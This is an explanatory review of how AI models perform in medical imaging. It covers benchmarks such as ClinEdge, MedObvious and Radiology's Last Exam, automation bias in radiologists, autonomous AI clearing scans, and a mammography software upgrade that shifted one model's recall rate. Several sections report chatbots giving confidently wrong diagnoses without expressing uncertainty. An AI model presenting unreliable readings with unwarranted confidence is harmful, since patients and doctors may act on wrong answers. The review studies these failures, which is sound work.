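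MedGemma had a milder version of this problem. Its probabilities distinguished X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one, with an AUC of 0.80, but it answered "yes" for only 38% of the X-rays that showed one. With a diagnostic model, a hospital could lower the threshold, as the Adelaide team did at Stanford, but a person using a chatbot sees only the answer "no".

Larger models didn't reliably do better. A version of Qwen ten times larger found 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces (4%) in the first collection, while a larger MedGemma found 57%, up from 38%. The study tested open models, most of them small, so it can't show how often the leading commercial models fail in this way.

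### Answers that don't depend on the image

A model can also answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the scan. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on picture-based diagnostic questions from two medical journals, with and without the pictures. Without them, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 87% to 83% on those from *JAMA*.

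The text of a medical question often contains enough clues for a diagnosis, so the researchers picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 38% right without the images and 66% with them, while guessing would get 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would.

The answer options seem to have helped GPT-5. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its accuracy without the image dropped to 20%. Question writers choose wrong answers that are plausible alternatives to the right one, so the original options together may have pointed to the disease. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data.

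In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They see this as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers. But 52% is well above chance, so GPT-5 often followed the new image. The researchers also accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

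In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues made similar swaps with newer open models and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small changed 15% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer and 14% when it didn't, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 did use the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. Some of those unchanged answers were probably ordinary misreadings of the new X-ray.

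A version of MedGemma that received only the question, without the X-ray, got 55% right. LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small scored lower even with the X-ray. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 52%. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma 4 mostly refused to answer, usually because the picture didn't show a chest. A set of simpler classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues had trained to detect individual findings answered "yes" to 84% of the questions about the cat. Any doctor would notice the cat, but classifiers like these can't flag an image as unsuitable unless their developers add a separate check.

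Commercial models released since GPT-5 still do worse on questions with images. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's entrance exams for specialist training. The best score was 95%, but the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on questions with an image as on the rest, and about a ninth as high when García-Hidalgo withheld the image. So the models did get useful information from the images, but not enough to match their performance on the other questions.

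### ClinEdge: 32 patients and seven AI systems

Exam questions usually come with a clean image and an accurate history. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) instead tests models on 32 real cases from its clinical team's practice and referral networks. Most are orthopedic. Thirty include an X-ray, CT or MRI, one has a photograph, and one has only text. Each case contains something the team expected to cause errors, such as a second injury, an unusual implant, or a patient who doesn't need surgery. The correct answer is what happened to the patient, including any surgical findings.

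The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2. They used the public websites at the highest reasoning settings, because patients and junior doctors use the models that way. Each model got one attempt at each case, with no hints.

Anurag Sharma, an orthopedic surgeon, gave each answer a pass or a fail. On the 11 multiple-choice cases, a system had to pick the right option and also read the image correctly. The other 21 cases asked for a written answer, which Sharma rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities and combined into a score:

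score = 0.40 × accuracy + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.15 × thoroughness + 0.15 × relevance.

Nineteen other physicians then reviewed every case and every grade, and settled disagreements by discussion and majority view.

The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%. Copilot and Sarvam did best with 8 of 32, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek did worst with 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All seven failed the same 11 cases. No system expressed uncertainty, asked for a better image or declined to answer on any case that it failed. (Four of Perplexity's attempts broke down for technical reasons and seem to count as failures, but this barely affects the total.)

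Sharma and colleagues chose the cases to be difficult for AI, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. They say a surgical trainee should be able to handle the cases, but no doctors took the test. They may also sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private, which gives them a commercial interest in a test that models fail.

### A broken leg and a broken kneecap

One of the four published cases involves a 25-year-old man who had been in a road accident two days earlier. The systems received an X-ray showing one fracture in his thigh bone and one in his kneecap, along with the question "What is the diagnosis?"

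Gemini and ChatGPT found both the broken thigh bone and the kneecap injury. Gemini scored 4.55, a weighted average of 5 for accuracy (40%), 4 for reasoning (30%), 4 for thoroughness (15%) and 5 for relevance (15%). ChatGPT scored 3.45. One system, probably Claude, found the broken thigh bone but missed the kneecap injury. Claude scored 2.60. DeepSeek, Copilot and Sarvam failed to diagnose the injury and got the minimum score of 1.00. The image failed to upload to Perplexity.

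Radiologists also make mistakes like missing the kneecap, because they tend to stop looking once they have found one abnormality. Missing the thigh bone as well is harder to explain, because a broken thigh bone after a car crash is usually easy to see. Without readings from other doctors, though, it isn't certain that this one was.

Four of the seven systems passed a multiple-choice version of the same case. The options probably helped, because a list that mentions two fractures can prompt a model to look for a second one.

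### A history that didn't match the image

In another case, the researchers deliberately wrote a patient history that conflicted with the image. To pass, a system had to report what the image showed rather than what the history suggested. The researchers have kept the details private so the case stays useful for testing future models.

All seven systems picked the correct option, but Sharma found from their explanations that three had either interpreted the image to fit the false history or given up on analyzing it independently. Counting those three as failures lowers the pass rate from 100% to 57%.

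A language model processes the patient's history and the image together, and its design doesn't give the image priority. A sentence about a fall makes the word "fracture" more likely before the image has any influence. This helps with most patients because histories are usually accurate. Doctors also use the history when they read scans, but a doctor who sees an intact bone can conclude that the history is wrong.

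A published case may show the same tendency with a true history. A 73-year-old woman had pain and swelling in her knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven systems failed, and most diagnosed a fracture around the implant. From the same single X-ray, some placed the fracture in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two also recommended replacing the implant, which the graders considered unnecessary. Systems responding to a visible break should have agreed on which bone it was in. It seems more likely that the words "fall", "pain" and "knee replacement" suggested a fracture and the models then assigned it a location.

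### Which of the 18 failure modes involve easy cases

Sharma's notes on the failed answers led to a catalog of 18 failure modes in five families.

| Family | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reading the image | Grossly misreading it; leaving out decisive findings; missing or inventing implants; missing subtle fractures; stopping at the first injury |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Wrong diagnosis; wrong diagnosis and treatment together; wrong treatment after a partly correct diagnosis; no specific procedure; the same treatment for two sides of different severity; poor choices between surgery and conservative care |
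| Using the history | Fitting the image to a false history; failing to connect the patient's situation with the symptoms |
| Consistency | Different answers on different dates; conflicting answers from different systems; uneven quality; uneven depth of explanation |
| Question format | Passing a case in one format and failing it in another |

Only some of these errors involve things that doctors find easy. Implants are the clearest example. In one case after surgery, systems described a fracture and a repair that had never existed, and missed the bright metal that was in the patient. Other examples are gross misreadings of an image and an incident in which one system stated that nobody had uploaded the CT scan, although it was attached.

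Doctors would struggle with many of the other cases. All seven systems missed a second hip fracture that Sharma and colleagues describe as hidden. The pelvic case requires deciding whether to operate from the front, the back or both, which is a question for a specialist surgeon. A model could get this wrong without missing anything obvious in the scan.

Sharma and colleagues also conclude that asking a second company's model is "not really a second opinion", because a majority of systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. The test design partly caused this agreement, since the team had built several of the wrong options from mistakes the systems had already made in their written answers. Across all the cases, two systems got the same verdict 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% expected by chance. This gives an error-consistency kappa of about 0.23,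 so their failures overlap only moderately.

### Left, right and the wrong body part

A radiologist checks that a scan shows the right body part, the right way round, before looking for disease. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on this step using grids of four or nine images. Some grids contained an image that didn't belong, such as a flipped scan or a different body part, and in others all the images matched. The best model scored 63%, compared with 88% for a human expert.

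The models did worst on the matching grids, where nothing was wrong. The expert correctly accepted 96% of these grids, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26% and GPT-5-nano 15%. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 3%, reporting a problem in almost every one. The small version of Qwen2.5-VL, the same model that couldn't find a single collapsed lung, was the top scorer overall. A model can evidently be relatively good at checking images and still be useless for a particular diagnosis.

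The commercial models in that study were old or small even in March 2026, so the results may not apply to the best current ones. The expert scored only 88%, so some of the tasks weren't obvious.

General-purpose models can confuse left and right on chest X-rays. Radiologists view these images as if facing the patient, so the patient's right lung is on the left of the image. *MedGround* (2026) used a general-purpose model to check descriptions of chest X-rays and found that it sometimes rejected correct ones because it ignored this convention. Adding a reminder to the instructions raised the share of descriptions it accepted from 89% to 97%. Hospitals could easily add such a reminder, but only if they know about the problem.

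*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that medical models often made basic errors, such as placing a lesion in the wrong lung. Training meant to improve them made some kinds of basic error more common.

The most recent test of whether models can tell left from right used animal photographs. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 18 models had to identify a body part and say which side of the animal it was on. Even when they named the part correctly, 17 of the 18 did no better than chance on the side. Stronger models were more likely to pick the mirror image of the correct answer. One possible explanation is that they answered from the viewer's side instead of the animal's. The same mistake on a chest X-ray would put a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the patient, but nobody has shown that these models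 make it on scans.

### Asking the same question again

ChatGPT gave one diagnosis for the woman with the knee replacement on the day Sharma's team graded it, and a different one on an earlier date. Companies can change the model behind a website at any time, so the difference may have come from an update or from randomness in how the model generates text.

Random variation also complicates one of ClinEdge's main findings. Six of the scenarios appeared as both multiple-choice and written questions, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the format. But each system answered each version only once, and some verdicts might have changed if the same question had been repeated. The format clearly mattered in one scenario, a neck problem that only one of the seven systems passed as multiple choice but all seven passed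 in writing. That scenario accounts for six of the 16 differences.

Datta and colleagues ran five models three times each on the same 50 difficult scans. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored fairly consistently from run to run, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were less consistent, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the least consistent. Claude's result is hard to interpret because its accuracy was only 1%. When nearly every score is zero, one or two lucky answers can make the runs look inconsistent.

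Two runs with similar totals can also give different answers. If each run gets 30 of 50 cases right, there may be as many as 40 cases that only one run got right, and each patient gets only one of those answers.

Even a low error rate on easy tasks adds up over repeated use. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind wrote 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 86% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Much of that drop would be expected even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

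Tasks that depend on visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though the images weren't medical. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these tasks than on text.

### Hard cases have improved faster than the evidence on easy ones

The first version of Radiology's Last Exam consisted of 50 scans of difficult cases, each with a single correct diagnosis. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees scored 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same scans through the website. It averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface, with totals of 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50.

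The second version of the test has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. So the best models now come close to radiologists on difficult scans, after trailing them by more than 50 percentage points in September 2025.

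General-purpose models still trail radiologists at judging when they might be wrong. The test's main score awards full points for a confident right answer, deducts as many for a confident wrong one, and counts "I don't know" as zero. The radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. If each correct answer earns 10 points and each wrong one loses 10, it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on half of the 80 cases it got wrong, for zero points each, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

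Researchers disagree about why the models make errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study of chest imaging in which a model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images in words. This suggests that the models have enough medical knowledge but have trouble extracting information from images, although an expert's description also reveals which details matter. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested models on 120 neurology cases, and neurologists attributed most of the errors to faulty reasoning instead. Even on cases with classic, unambiguous signs, the best medically trained model got only 30% right. However, the researchers had removed trivial cases, so these may not have been easy in the sense used here.

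None of these studies tested the same current models on separate sets of easy and hard scans, so it isn't clear whether models have improved as much on easy cases as on hard ones. Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score on Radiology's Last Exam but passed only 7 of ClinEdge's 32 cases. The low ClinEdge score doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails on easy scans, because ClinEdge also includes hard cases and covers treatment as well as diagnosis.

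The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 70 mock papers from a retired part of the UK radiology exam, in which trainees had to read a series of X-rays quickly. None of the models passed a single paper. This is the closest thing to a test of routine reading, but the company that ran it has its own radiology model and therefore had an interest in the result. A count of passes also doesn't show whether the models failed narrowly or missed findings that every trainee would see.

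## Whether doctors notice when the AI is wrong

One hopeful argument is that AI errors on easy scans are harmless, because the doctor will read those scans correctly whatever the AI's answer, and the patient will get the right treatment. AI would then still be useful for the hard scans.

Breast screening gives this argument some support. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and also helped them detect cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, they found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and the rate of interval cancers was no worse. If radiologists had often overlooked obvious tumors because the AI hadn't marked them, some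 of those tumors should have turned up later as interval cancers, though a few such cases would not have shown up in the averages.

The argument works only if a doctor opens the scan, opens it soon enough, and judges it independently of the AI. MASAI met the first condition because its design required at least one radiologist to read every mammogram, but other systems don't require a doctor to open every scan.

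### Scans that no doctor opens

Some European clinics already let AI clear scans on its own. MedImaging International's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) reported that ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first fully autonomous imaging product with a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. ChestLink issues final reports on chest X-rays in which it detects nothing abnormal. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas uses it for employee and driver checkups. Breast screening may follow, since Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the company Vara received certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review.

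If no doctor looks at a scan, no doctor can catch the AI's errors on it, even obvious ones, so the seriousness of the missed findings matters most. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a study in which Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark compared how serious AI and human misses were on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, classed 1,231 of the X-rays as abnormal and 730 as having nothing worth acting on. The AI was a commercial product that scores 85 findings. Its maker rescaled the scores and used the highest one as the overall score for each X-ray.

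The hospitals' original reports had listed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays as normal, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it missed the same number. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether the AI or a person had made it. A miss was "critical" if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew about the finding, or asked for follow-up imaging.

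The AI's misses were more serious than the radiologists'. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports critical miss rates of 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists. For the less serious "clinically significant" misses, the rates were 4.1% and 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the AI and the radiologists had the same sensitivity but differed in how much harm their errors could do, as in the invented example of 500 scans.

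Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret findings in light of the patient's situation and the AI does not. Radiologists may also leave trivial findings out of a report on purpose. Those omissions would count as misses here and make the radiologists' errors look milder.

However, a finding can be critical without being easy to see. The published examples of critical findings that the AI missed include a faint rib fracture, which the radiologist's report also missed, and a tumor that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining.

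A hospital can reduce the danger by choosing a more cautious threshold. Wright reports in *AI Tool Helps Identify Unremarkable Chest X-Rays* that the AI did at least as well as the radiologists on critical misses once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At 98% sensitivity, it could clear 52.7% of the normal X-rays, or about 385, along with about 25 abnormal ones. Roughly one in 16 of the X-rays that nobody opened would then be abnormal, though few of those findings would be critical. At the most cautious setting, 99.9% sensitivity, it could clear about 179 normal X-rays and one abnormal one. Most of these hospital patients had something wrong, so the share of abnormal X-rays would be much smaller among healthy drivers at a checkup.

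A Spanish trial tested this kind of system on mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* explains that Elías-Cabot and colleagues evaluated the exams of 31,301 women in parallel with standard double reading and a strategy in which the AI cleared low-risk exams and radiologists read the rest with its help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 54 found only by the AI strategy and 24 found only by standard reading.

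Of those 24 cancers, the AI had labeled 11 as low risk, so no radiologist in the AI strategy had looked at them. That is about one cancer for every 2,800 women. Most of the 11 were subtle, but one or two may have been plain to see, and nobody would have found those at screening without the standard readings running alongside. Radiologists looked at the other 13 with the AI's help and still missed them.

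### Scans that a doctor opens too late

Many hospitals keep a doctor in charge of every scan but use AI to reorder the queue, a practice known as worklist triage. Scans that the AI flags as urgent go to the front. If the AI misses an obvious collapsed lung, the radiologist will still see it on opening the X-ray, but that will happen later because flagged scans go first, even those that arrived after it.

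Queueing theory has a standard formula for this delay. If scans arrive at random and the radiologist would otherwise read them in order of arrival, then

average wait for an unflagged scan = average wait without triage / (1 − *f*),

where *f* is the share of the radiologist's shift that flagged scans take up. Suppose that the average wait without triage is 60 minutes, the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, and flagged scans take up 20% of the shift. A flagged scan then waits 7.5 minutes on average and an unflagged one waits 75. The missed collapsed lung waits 15 minutes longer than it would have without any AI, and more than an hour longer than if the AI had flagged it.

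False alarms make this worse because they also go to the front of the queue. If the AI flagged twice as many scans, and these took up 40% of the shift, an unflagged scan would wait 100 minutes. An extra fifteen or forty minutes rarely matters for a broken wrist but can be dangerous for a patient with a tension pneumothorax.

The formula leaves out how departments handle urgent scans. Doctors usually mark urgent scans when they order them, so an emergency that the AI misses may be delayed only slightly if it keeps that mark. The delay could be much longer if staff assume that a scan without an AI flag can wait until morning.

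In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection and triage tools can also slow reading down, because radiologists have to check whether each detection is real.

### A doctor who sees the AI's answer first

In most hospitals, a doctor reads the scan with the AI's result on the screen or one click away. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what happens when a second reader can see the first reader's marks. The researchers used mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI were the first readers. Four other radiologists then read every exam and could accept the first reader's marks, reject them or add their own.

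For each exam, the researchers chose at random whether the marks came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists. They also chose at random whether to tell the second reader the source. All the marks were plain boxes, so the second reader couldn't recognize the source by style.

Each of the four radiologists judged both breasts of each woman, which made 1,760 readings, 368 of them of a breast with cancer. The second readers missed the cancer in 45 of these readings. (Several of the 45 may involve the same tumor.)

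| What the first reader did | Readings of breasts with cancer | Missed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Missed the cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |

The second readers did not read any exams unaided for comparison, so these results cannot establish whether an unmarked breast leads doctors to miss cancers. A faint tumor would be hard for both readers even if they never saw each other's work. The second readers also found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, so they were not simply copying.

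The 32 shared misses include cases where the first reader was a human as well as cases where it was the AI. The paper doesn't separate them, but its other figures allow an estimate. The second readers' final sensitivity was 85.2% after an AI first reading and 90.7% after a human one. With about 184 cancer readings in each group, that is about 27 misses after the AI and 17 after a human. All 13 of the correct marks that second readers rejected were the AI's, so about 14 of the shared misses followed an AI miss and about 17 followed a human one. A miss by the AI therefore doesn't seem to have influenced doctors more than a miss by a colleague.

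Those 13 rejections show that doctors can also trust AI too little. The second readers never rejected a correct mark from a human first reader. Dislike of AI can't fully explain the difference, because in six of the 13 cases the second readers didn't know the mark came from the AI. The AI raised more false alarms, which may have made its correct marks look less convincing, and some of its boxes may have fitted the tumor poorly.

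Knowing whether the first reader was AI or a person helped the second readers correct errors. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of exams when they knew, and in 13.6% when they didn't. Most corrections removed false alarms.

Doctors seem to correct the AI's false alarms more often when the mistake is plain. Second readers corrected 63% of false alarms involving large, coarse calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognize as harmless, compared with 46% of those involving microcalcifications and 21% of those involving benign masses. Yet they let more than a third of the plain mistakes stand, in a test where they had no other patients waiting.

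### Experiments with wrong AI results

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's answer against one's own evidence. To measure it, researchers give doctors wrong answers and see how many they accept. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

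| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures exaggerate the danger to patients in some ways. A rating one step away from the correct one counts as wrong even when it would not change the patient's care. The figures also compare how radiologists did with good and bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that the results can't be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

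A 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues did include an unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 exams without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists.

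Both experiments used invented errors, but Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real ones in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the UK's screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Remembering the mammograms from the first round should have helped the readers in the second, so the fall is hard to explain without the AI's influence.

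Eye tracking showed that the readers also searched these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced searching left cancers undetected. This may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain losing nearly half of the cancers. Some readers probably looked at the tumor and decided that it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

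The same software made readers more accurate on the 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm, raising median specificity from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the software had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious without the software, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, readers responded to the AI in much the same way on both kinds of case, and the reassurance happened to be right for the healthy women.

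False alarms mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The AI's false alarms included normal variations in the shape of the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time both with and without AI.

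### What the experiments say about easy cases

These studies show that wrong AI results can sway even experienced doctors, but they provide much less evidence about easy cases. The readers in Taib's study missed 29% of the cancers without AI, so most of those cancers were not easy. Pesapane's team chose changes small enough to be plausible, and a rating that is off by one category is quite different from a report of "no fracture" on a hip that is broken right through.

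The limited evidence suggests that doctors are most easily swayed by an AI when they are unsure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology study in which readers followed an AI assistant's incorrect suggestions on hard cases, although the assistant improved their results overall. A doctor who can see a displaced fracture will probably ignore an AI that reports no fracture.

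That protection depends on the doctor looking in the right place. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI is right, but if it flags a harmless spot and misses a tumor elsewhere, it draws attention away from the tumor. Radiologists can also miss something obvious without AI, as the ones who overlooked the gorilla did. Automation bias is therefore probably weaker on easy cases than these experiments suggest, but it is unlikely to be zero.

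It is also unclear how the AI's error rate affects the result. In these experiments, between about a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong, far more than in practice. Doctors who noticed so many mistakes may have become warier than usual. In a hospital where the AI is right for months at a time, doctors may be less alert when it occasionally misses something obvious.

### Ways to keep the doctor's reading independent

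The simplest safeguard is for doctors to read the scan before they see the AI's result. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest available protection against being anchored to someone else's answer, but the evidence from Pesapane's own experiment is weak. When the radiologists recorded their own rating first, they still wrongly changed it to match the AI in 33.9% of the altered cases (61), compared with 36.1% (65) when they saw the AI's rating first. This difference could easily be due to chance.

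*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, also had participants answer before they saw the AI's result. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). Based on the overall figures, AI feedback improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time, but some patients are worse off because their doctor gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

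Reading the image before seeing the AI's output may work better for easy cases than these results imply. The doctor searches the whole image before the AI can narrow the search, and a doctor who has already found an obvious tumor is unlikely to dismiss it because the AI didn't flag it. But reading first can't stop an unsure doctor from switching to the AI's answer.

Independent reading and delayed AI results also reduce the time savings that justify buying the software, according to Dayanandan and Lall (2025) in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*. They propose software that takes the doctor through a chest X-ray region by region, from the airways to the diaphragm, and shows its evidence at each step. Clinicians liked the idea in interviews, but none of the 16 was a radiologist, and the interviews didn't measure whether the software would help doctors catch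 more errors.

Commercial pressure may discourage radiologists from forming independent opinions. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes an investigational Aidoc product that interprets the scan and drafts the whole report. A radiologist who starts from a finished draft has to make a deliberate effort to form a separate opinion.

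Explanations such as heat maps may also help doctors notice errors. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice 36.1% of the time without heat maps and 17.8% of the time with them. But they always saw the heat maps last, after reading the same exams twice, so familiarity with the exams may explain some of the drop. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings by hand. If the heat maps still came from the unaltered AI, they may have conflicted with the false ratings and exposed the errors. When a network makes a real mistake, the heat map comes from the same faulty calculation and may match the wrong answer.

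AuntMinnie reports that in the 2026 chest imaging study mentioned earlier, better-written explanations from a language model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions, but raised by 71% the odds that they would accept an incorrect one.

Warnings also have mixed results. Second readers in the breast screening study corrected more errors when they knew the source of the marks. But the review for sonographers describes chest X-ray experiments in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that software should show the probability of each result, and that hospitals should teach doctors how the system reasons and make them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing the probability would help with a cancer scored just below the threshold, but it could make doctors more likely to miss an obvious fracture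 that the AI scores near zero.

Developers can also try to make the AI miss fewer cancers. Taib's team wants them to prioritize this when they design the software and set its threshold, because readers may dismiss false alarms. But the team doesn't want more marks, since readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Lowering the threshold alone would add marks, so meeting both aims probably requires a better model.

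Pesapane advises radiologists to write a brief note whenever they and the AI disagree, so that after a year the department has a record of where the tool fails on the department's patients. Pesapane also advises doctors to notice when they are reading faster than usual, but admits that they can't perceive automation bias in themselves. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, writes in an editorial quoted by Hall that doctors who are used to an AI that performs well may not notice when a software update to the mammography machine or the AI changes the AI's results. She advises testing the AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents the hospital's own patients.

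## A mammography software upgrade, and testing a model on local data

Clauser's warning about software updates had already come true in Scotland. Between 2016 and 2019, the breast screening service for the Aberdeen area upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines. The people reading the images did about as well as before. But researchers later ran a commercial AI model on the same images and found it would have recalled about three times as many women for further tests after the upgrade than before.

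### The upgrade in Aberdeen

The researchers tested Mia, a model from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening exams. Two people had read each exam at the time, with a third to settle disagreements, and they had found 450 cancers. Mia gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recalling a woman was 0.1117. All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

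Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the exams well. But at the preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron therefore used 16,204 exams from the service to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938.

The researchers plotted Mia's recall rate month by month at the new threshold and saw a sudden jump on four of the machines, on a different date for each. According to the image file headers, which record how the machine made each image, each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

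| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The different dates are good evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the patients would probably have affected all the machines at once. Mia's own software stayed the same throughout.

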